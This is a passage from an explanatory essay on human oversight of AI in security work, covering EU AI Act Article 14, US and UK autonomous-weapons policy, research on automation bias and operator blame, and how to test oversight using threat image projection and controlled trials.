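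Security organisations can create the same conflict when two teams receive different outputs. One airport team might see the AI's clearance and load the suitcase while another sees the positive swab and looks for the owner. A precedence rule could require staff to hold the suitcase after a positive swab until a named supervisor releases it. Everyone who receives either output, including contractors and neighbouring agencies, has to know the rule and practise following it.

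Any fixed rule about which source takes precedence will sometimes enforce the wrong answer. An organisation should therefore choose the rule by comparing the harm each error would do, and revise it after reviewing cases, when nobody is under pressure. Such a rule matters most when people have seconds to act and must coordinate their actions. An intelligence analyst with a week to assess a troop movement is better off weighing the two sources herself.

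### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of the seven conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many uses in policing, border control and biometrics. Most of these duties fall on the provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) and some on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The table summarises the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* and adds a question that each clause does not answer.

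| Clause | Requirement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | What evidence would show that oversight is effective? |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | How should an operator weigh public safety against a traveller's rights? |
| 14(3) | Safeguards must suit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, identifies them for the deployer to apply, or does both | What if the deployer cannot afford the staff that the safeguards assume? |
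| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and detect malfunctions | How can they detect errors that leave no trace? |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Does awareness change what they do? |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | Do the explanations reveal errors or only make the output more persuasive? |
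| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | How long do they have? |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | What if no state is safe? |
| 14(5) | At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | May the second person see the first person's answer? |

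The duties in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they are less absolute than they look in a table. Clause (b) is one of the weakest because it requires awareness of automation bias but no feature that counteracts it. A warning can reduce the bias people pick up from a faulty AI, as Vicente and Matute found, but it does not identify which output is wrong.

Clause (d) of Article 14 gives operators the power to reverse an output "in any particular situation". That covers formal authority, but the article sets no minimum time for a decision and does not protect an operator who makes an honest mistake. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

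The two-person check covers systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, such as cameras that search a crowd for faces on a watchlist, but not passport gates that only confirm whether a traveller is the person in the document. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the check does not apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Security organisations would most often use such systems in these fields, so the protection depends heavily on national law.

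None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and migration among the stand-alone systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the date for AI components of the EU's large-scale border and justice databases.

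### Defence policy in the United States and Britain

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

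The directive addresses several of the seven conditions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off and must be able to see the system's status. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further input. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt.

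In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can be involved by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. The policy gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person could react.

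The two policies are more alike than their wording suggests. Britain rules out a category of weapon, while the United States relies on a review procedure, but each policy depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate". Both also allow people to exercise their judgement before the system is switched on. In that case, a sensor reading that contradicts the target identification during an attack may not reach anyone who can act on it.

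### Five seconds before firing

In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

The paper argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a technical report on telling friendly forces from hostile ones. Driving is a weak substitute for targeting because a driver mainly has to see where the other cars are, whereas a weapons operator may have to question what the display shows and check it against another source.

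The paper's Patriot example also weakens its case for a five-second minimum, because the paper argues that a crew with less than ten seconds could not meaningfully override the system. Missile defence would probably be exempt too, so the rule might not have applied to the accidents that the paper uses to justify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation accept that five seconds is a lower bound and that operators also need training and good displays.

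A law would need to specify what happens if the operator does nothing within the five seconds. The paper calls for human approval to be the default, which implies that the weapon should not fire. If it launched automatically when the countdown ended, the operator would have the same five seconds but much less control.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes nearly the opposite view in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that last-moment overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm in combat. His example is a white van that matches a vague intelligence report. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should decide beforehand how much risk of missing an attacker and how much risk of killing civilians is acceptable. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of its attacks.

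He is right that a tired soldier should not have to decide on the spot how to balance the two errors, but he is criticising overrides by an operator who has no more information than the system. A contradicting source can give the operator more. If a second sensor picks up children's voices near the van, the operator has information that the targeting model lacks, and a designer could not have anticipated every such fact.

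### Whether human override improves results

An operator who has the authority, time and responsibility to override an AI may still do it badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green proposes that agencies submit for public review their justification for using an algorithm at all and their evidence that the proposed oversight works.

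Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

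In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams in which people directed the AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident.

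In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested professionals who had nearly everything they needed to override a decision. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist labelled each of the five answers right or wrong, so the fair mark was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for the others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a human colleague or an AI, and the teacher then entered her own mark.

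| Error in the original mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers shown a harsh mark ended up further from the fair mark when the harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label increased this gap by 22% after statistical adjustment, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most to harsh AI marks, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

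The researchers suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent. That explanation is shaky because teachers generally rated human graders as more able, and the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had entered their marks.

The size of the errors that remained under both labels matters more than the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by three points. Teachers had the answer in front of them, unlimited authority over the mark and no apparent time pressure, yet on average they removed only about a third to a half of the error. They had little at stake, since the student was fictional and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Still, the experiment shows that having the power to override does not guarantee the willingness to use it.

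### Replies from accountability and law

Defenders of human override can fairly reply that most of the experiments behind these averages gave people no evidence beyond what the AI had, whereas an officer with a swab result has some. An organisation might also accept slightly lower average accuracy to have someone who can stop a rare disaster.

Other arguments for human override do not depend on accuracy. A court can question an officer about why she detained a traveller and punish her if she acted recklessly, but it cannot do either to a face-matching model. For some automated decisions, EU data protection law gives people the right to obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. A person wrongly matched to a suspect needs someone who can listen to his alibi and release him.

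Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A force that could not override its weapon and stop the attack after learning this would have trouble complying.

Santoro replies that responsibility can extend along the whole chain. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and courts could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. This would be an improvement, but it would not replace the operator, because punishing an engineer two years later does not help the traveller in the cell or the family in the van.

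These replies justify giving someone real power over the decision, but not keeping a person at the screen for appearance's sake, which is the practice Green criticises.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations that judge oversight by how often operators override the AI may be unable to tell the best officers from the worst, because their override rates can be almost the same. In the checkpoint example, the AI clears 94,915 items, ten of them wrongly. A perfect officer would override 0.01% of these clearances, and an officer who never looked at the screen would override none. The AI also flags 5,085 items. A perfect officer would override 98.2% of these flags, and an officer who dismissed every flag unread would override 100%.

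A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right. It could also mean that operators defer to it, lack the time or authority to object, or fear the consequences. Some may correct errors informally, for example by asking a colleague to rescan a bag, without recording an override. A high rate could mean that the AI performs poorly or that operators reject good advice.

The useful figures are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and measuring either requires finding out which outputs were wrong. Annett and Giordano recommend decision logs that others can audit, which would help if they recorded what the operator saw, how long she had and why she acted. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment complains that people usually assume oversight works without testing it.

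### How operators come to carry the blame

An operator who formally has the last word is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the legal and moral blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of a technology she may have had little control over. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the design had also contributed.

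The aftermath of Überlingen fits her argument only in part, because the controller came to represent the disaster but official blame reached his employer, Skyguide. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised Skyguide most widely, and that the company accepted failings in its training and safety management. In 2004, a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

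The expectation of blame also changes decisions before any accident happens. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, A the blame the officer expects for accepting a wrong output and B the blame for overriding a right one. To protect herself, she should override only if

p > B / (A + B)

If she expects four times as much blame for needlessly delaying a flight as for wrongly trusting a machine that everyone else trusted, she will not act until she is 80% sure that the AI is wrong. An organisation that considers a missed bomb 1,000 times as harmful as a needless search would want her to act at about 0.1%, and no improvement to the swab would close that gap.

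Managers could close much of this gap by promising not to punish an officer who holds a bag for a stated, reasonable cause, even if the bag turns out to be harmless. They would still have to deal with officers who hold bags out of prejudice or carelessness, so the protection should depend on the recorded reason, not the outcome.

### Where premise 4 holds

An organisation has more control over premise 4 than over the other three. It cannot easily change how people respond to conflicting advice, but it can move a stop button, extend a deadline or rewrite a rule. It can also find many failures cheaply by running a drill in which an officer tries to stop a suitcase.

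The premise is reasonable for baggage screening and passport checks, where a short delay does little harm and the officer can get more evidence. It is just as reasonable for intelligence assessment, if superiors will listen. On computer networks, it depends on whether the organisation has prepared a harmless way to isolate a machine. For a watchlist match, it depends on whether the police wait for confirmation before making an arrest.

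Human override fails when the system acts faster than a person can understand the contradiction, as some missile defences must. A conflicting sensor reading then helps only if the designers have decided in advance what it should do, such as block the launch unless an operator confirms the target. In some attacks, blocking the launch would be fatal, so the decision has to rest on the sensors and rules that people chose beforehand.

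## Testing whether oversight works

Two suppliers may each report that their X-ray AI catches 90% of threats, but these figures don't show how many threats an officer will catch when she uses both systems. In the checkpoint example, she caught between 81 and 99 of 100 threats, depending on the rule for acting on the systems' flags. She would catch fewer if she also waved bags through whenever the queue grew. The organisation therefore has to measure her decisions as well as the systems' outputs.

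Even a change to the display can alter the result. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched simulated subway X-rays for weapons with the help of an automated aid. Some used a version that caught 90% of the targets and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless bags. Zhou compared their performance with the aid's on a standard measure of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless items:

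d′ = z(share of targets flagged) − z(share of harmless items flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The aid alone scored 2.56. When it displayed only "Danger" or "Safe", the students who used it scored about 11% higher than that. When it could also display "Warning" and "Possible safe", the same students scored only 1.87. A person with that score who made both kinds of error equally often would catch about 83% of the targets, fewer than the aid by itself.

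Only six students used this version, and 30% of the bags contained targets, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Zhou also excluded one participant because he was less accurate than the aid, but a test of oversight needs to count such results. Nobody searched the bags without the aid, so it is unclear how well the students would have done alone.

### A trial with four arrangements

A fuller trial would compare four arrangements on the same set of bags.

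| Arrangement | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | How well people do the job without a machine |
| Operator with the first system | How much that system helps or misleads them |
| Operator with the first system and the contradicting source | Whether the source improves their decisions |
| Both systems with no operator | Whether the operator adds anything |

The arrangement without an operator needs a fixed rule, such as searching every bag that either system flags. Software can apply the rule to stored outputs, so this comparison takes little work. It is worth making because a person working with AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone.

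The organisation should assign officers to the other three arrangements at random and show each officer a given bag only once, since she might remember it. She should have her usual training, deadlines and power to open a bag, and should know as much about the AI as she would in service. Kokje and colleagues gave participants different accuracy figures for the same AI in an earlier experiment. Participants followed it more when the figure was high, although its real accuracy had not changed.

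The standard for successful oversight depends on the operator's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In a handover, a person takes control from the AI. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, oversight reduces the risks from both the AI and human intervention. An organisation can test a handover with a drill, but to test for synergy it needs to compare results with and without an operator.

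### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms | Separate counts for each arrangement, weighted by cost |
| Wrong outputs caught | The share of the first system's errors that the operator corrects |
| Right outputs rejected | The share of its correct outputs that the operator overrides |
| Decision time | The typical decision, the slowest ones and the time spent on searches |
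| Workload | Alerts per shift, operators' own ratings and mistakes in their other duties |
| Change over months | All of these at intervals, plus a test without either system |

For flags and clearances separately, the organisation should report how many wrong outputs officers caught and how many right ones they rejected. If the two are combined, an officer who dismisses most flags and accepts every clearance could appear to strike a sensible balance. If officers answer before they see the AI's output, the trial can also report how many wrong first answers they correct and how many right ones they keep.

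Overall accuracy can improve while missed threats, the errors that matter most, become more common. Suppose a second AI helps officers dismiss the first AI's false alarms, but also leads them to dismiss some correct flags. The invented results below are for 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain threats.

| Result | Officer with the first system | Officer with both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed | 20 | 40 |
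| Needless searches | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.98% | 97.96% |
| Weighted cost, if one miss is as harmful as 1,000 needless searches | 25,000 | 42,000 |

Accuracy rises by about three percentage points, but twice as many threats get through. The weighted cost is

cost = misses × harm of a miss + false alarms × harm of a false alarm

People may disagree about whether a missed bomb is 1,000 or 100,000 times as harmful as a needless search. They can often choose between two systems without settling this, by working out the ratio at which the systems would be equally good. Here the second system avoids 3,000 needless searches but misses 20 more bombs, so it is better only if a miss is less than 150 times as harmful as a search. Both estimates are far above 150, so people who hold either one would reject the second system.

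Officers' habits and skills change over months. Zhou's sessions lasted about 45 minutes, too short for anyone to lose practice or tire of false alarms. A checkpoint could repeat its measurements after one, three and six months. The test without either system would show whether officers had become worse at reading X-rays themselves.

### Three million bags

The most important cases are the first system's misses. Suppose an organisation wants to show, with 95% confidence, that officers fail to catch fewer than 1% of these misses. If their true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in n independent cases would be

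0.99ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases would be about 4.9%, so a run of 300 without a failure suggests that the rate is lower. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed without a failure is three divided by the maximum rate being tested for, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases.

The checkpoint AI misses ten threats in every 100,000 items. It would have to screen 3 million items to produce 300 misses, which would take 600 days at 5,000 items a day. Staff could then identify all the misses only by opening all 2.85 million items that the AI had cleared.

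A run without failures is also unlikely, because people in the experiments on automation bias often failed to correct a third or more of the machine's errors. A single failure raises the number of cases required from about 300 to 473. If officers fail to correct 40% of the AI's misses, 300 cases are enough to estimate that rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. But if a second source cut the rate to 30%, the trial would need about 350 AI misses with that source and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would take about 7 million items for that many misses to occur naturally.

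These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. The formula for the effective number of AI judges also applies here. If decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, ten cases from each of 30 officers give about as much information as 158 independent cases, while 100 cases from each of three officers give only about as much as 28. A trial should therefore recruit many officers, even if each sees fewer test cases.

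### Planting threats in X-ray images

Because natural misses are rare, an organisation has to plant cases with known answers. Airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. A screening officer sees the combined image during ordinary work and decides whether it contains a threat. The system records her answer and tells her afterwards that the threat was a projection.

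Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require threat image projection. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who detect too few of the projected threats must take remedial training and pass a test before screening bags again. At the European airport they studied, officers detected 88% of the projected threats.

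That rate may overstate how well they would detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic in at least one respect. A threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

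An officer could therefore learn to spot projections without getting better at spotting weapons. The airport also used each stored threat about 376 times a year on average, so officers may have come to recognise some of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, whereas an 88% detection rate means a miss rate of 12%. The figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but the gap is a good reason to send testers through the checkpoint with physical objects as well.

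Testing the swab requires physical objects, because a projected image of a bomb leaves no chemical residue. Physical objects are also useful for testing a second X-ray model, which might detect the edges of a projected image or miss a threat that it would find in a genuine scan. Where possible, the test threats should be ones that the first system actually misses. If the trial team told the AI to clear an obvious gun, officers would face a kind of error that the AI may never make.

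### Rare targets

Planting threats makes them more common, which can change how people search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on this effect, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In the same line of research, people searching X-ray images of baggage missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

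Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the effect in 125 new US airport officers who searched simulated bags in five blocks. The officers detected a larger share of targets when targets were common, and some of the improvement carried over to the next block, when targets were rare again.

The rarity of threats seems to affect people's willingness to report them more than their ability to recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. They missed more targets but typically raised fewer false alarms.

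The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported bigger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Most of the studies used target rates of 2–5%, and few went below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about a checkpoint where one bag in 1,000 contains a threat. A baggage-screening game included items that appeared at closer to that rate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't trained officers, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

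A test in which half the bags contain threats will probably make officers look better at catching them than they are in real screening, where threats are rare. It could also make officers look more prone to false alarms than they are. A supplier who reports only such a test has not shown how officers perform on the job.

### How planting changes the search

TIP may improve the performance it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who looked for the letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and circled it after the student answered, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

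In the next experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, as students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often but did not inspect more shapes before giving up. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from expecting more targets and did not depend on the feedback.

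If officers behave the same way, those at an airport that projects mostly guns will look mainly for guns, and their high detection rate will be weak evidence that they can find explosives. Wolfe found a similar problem in early work where half of all images contained a target, but some kinds of target were rarer than others. People missed 11% of the most common kind but 52% of the kind that appeared in only 1% of images. A checkpoint should therefore vary its planted threats and keep some types out of routine use, to test officers on threats they don't expect.

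Feedback may have side effects. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result of every decision, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. TIP avoids much of this problem by giving feedback about planted threats. But of seven remedies Wolfe's team tried earlier, only short periods with frequent targets and feedback improved detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these periods also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

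Planted errors can also change how much officers trust the AI. If the checkpoint planted one AI miss in every 1,000 bags, it would collect 300 cases in 300,000 bags instead of 3 million. But AI misses would be 11 times as common as usual, and about one clearance in 860 would be wrong instead of one in 9,500. Kokje and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI according to its accuracy, without being told how accurate it was. Officers in the test might therefore check clearances more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

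One way to estimate this effect is to plant errors at different rates for different groups of officers. If the group with fewer planted errors catches a smaller share of them, ordinary performance is probably even worse. If the airport plants threats permanently, the extra vigilance becomes a useful part of ordinary work, at least for the types of threat it plants.

### Making the contradicting source fail

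The organisation needs to know how operators behave when the contradicting source is missing or wrong, as well as when it works normally. A trial in which the source works normally covers only the last case.

| Test | What the trial team does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the source | Switches it off after several months of use | Officers miss more threats than colleagues who never had it |
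| Make it wrong | Adds objections to some of the first system's correct outputs | Officers give in even when the evidence in the image is clear |
| Make both systems wrong | Plants threats that both systems clear | Officers catch fewer of these threats than officers working alone |
| Change the conditions | Introduces new bags, scanners or threats after training | Performance falls and the usual reports don't reveal it |

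Turning off the source tests whether officers have become less careful because they expect it to catch mistakes. Real threats may arrive during the test, so a separate team should review the same bags.

The test in which both systems are wrong is the easiest to overlook, because no disagreement draws attention to the error. To prepare it, the organisation has to find threats that both systems miss, which also shows how much their errors overlap. The test should also include false alarms that both systems raise, especially for face matching.

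In a trial, objections should also be right about as often as they will be in service. *Science & Security* (2021), CASRA's newsletter on airport security research, reports a comparison of three automated systems that detect explosives in cabin bags. Whether operators complied with an alarm depended on how likely the bag was to contain a target. The newsletter recommends clear instructions for operators if fewer than half of the alarmed bags contain explosives. In the checkpoint example, only one in 528 of the second AI's objections points to a threat. A trial in which half of them did would reveal almost nothing about how officers respond after a week of fruitless searches.

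### From checklists to experiments

Regulators have to decide how much of this testing to require. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects methods for testing compliance with the EU AI Act's oversight duties to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that officers have attended training, but not to find out whether a tired officer will press the button when the AI disagrees with her.

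Experiments can test whether oversight works, but they require expertise in user research, which a small police force or port authority may not have. It would be reasonable to use a checklist for the features it can verify and run experiments only to test how operators behave. Airport screening already combines the two approaches: officers must hold a qualification and reach a minimum detection rate on projected threats.

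Other kinds of security work need different test cases.

| Setting | Possible test cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passport control | Volunteers who present passports belonging to lookalikes | Volunteers may be less convincing than practised impostors |
| Watchlist matching | Old cases with confirmed identities, mixed into the daily queue | Cases that investigators confirmed may be easier than most |
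| Cyber defence | A simulated attack that the analysts don't know about | The testers can use only methods they know |
| Military identification | Simulators and exercises with a mix of civilian and military aircraft | Crews expect to meet an enemy |

The rarity of targets matters in these settings too. Weatherford (2021) describes an experiment in which untrained participants compared a face with an ID card. They were more likely to accept a fake card when only 10% of the cards were fake, and feedback made this worse. A passport trial in which half the travellers are impostors could therefore make officers look much more alert than they are at a border post where impostors are rare.

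Military exercises may bias crews in the opposite direction from peacetime duty, because a crew that meets hostile aircraft every few minutes will be quick to identify the next one as hostile. An exercise should include long periods in which every aircraft is civilian, although commanders may resent paying for uneventful hours.

### Questions for a buyer

Before deployment, a buyer should have answers to these questions from a trial with its own staff and equipment.

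| Question | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| Have operators like ours used both systems together? | The supplier has only separate accuracy figures |
| Which threats do both systems miss? | Operators also let through a type of threat that they are there to stop |
| Does the second source reduce costly errors? | The weighted cost of misses and false alarms rises |
| Do operators still take its objections seriously after several months? | They routinely dismiss correct ones |
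| Can they deal with every objection in time? | Bags leave before anyone has checked them |
| What happens when the source fails? | Misses rise above their earlier level and there is no backup |
| Does an override take effect? | Staff load a bag after an officer has ordered them to hold it |
| Who approves changes to either system? | The supplier can change a model without a new test |

The buyer should set the limits for each result before the trial begins, because being strict will be harder once the equipment is in place. A trial too small to detect a serious rise in misses should not count as a pass. If the two systems do better without an operator, the buyer should rethink the operator's role before going ahead, though it may still need an operator for evidence that the systems lack or to answer for the decision.

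Updates meant to make people more careful also need testing. Kahn and colleagues recount that in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the automated steering. The company sent out a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks, but it provided no training, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. The following April, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

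The buyer also needs someone with the authority to suspend the system if operators report errors that the trial didn't find. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, which relied on an accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was faulty. The system was not AI, but its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices.
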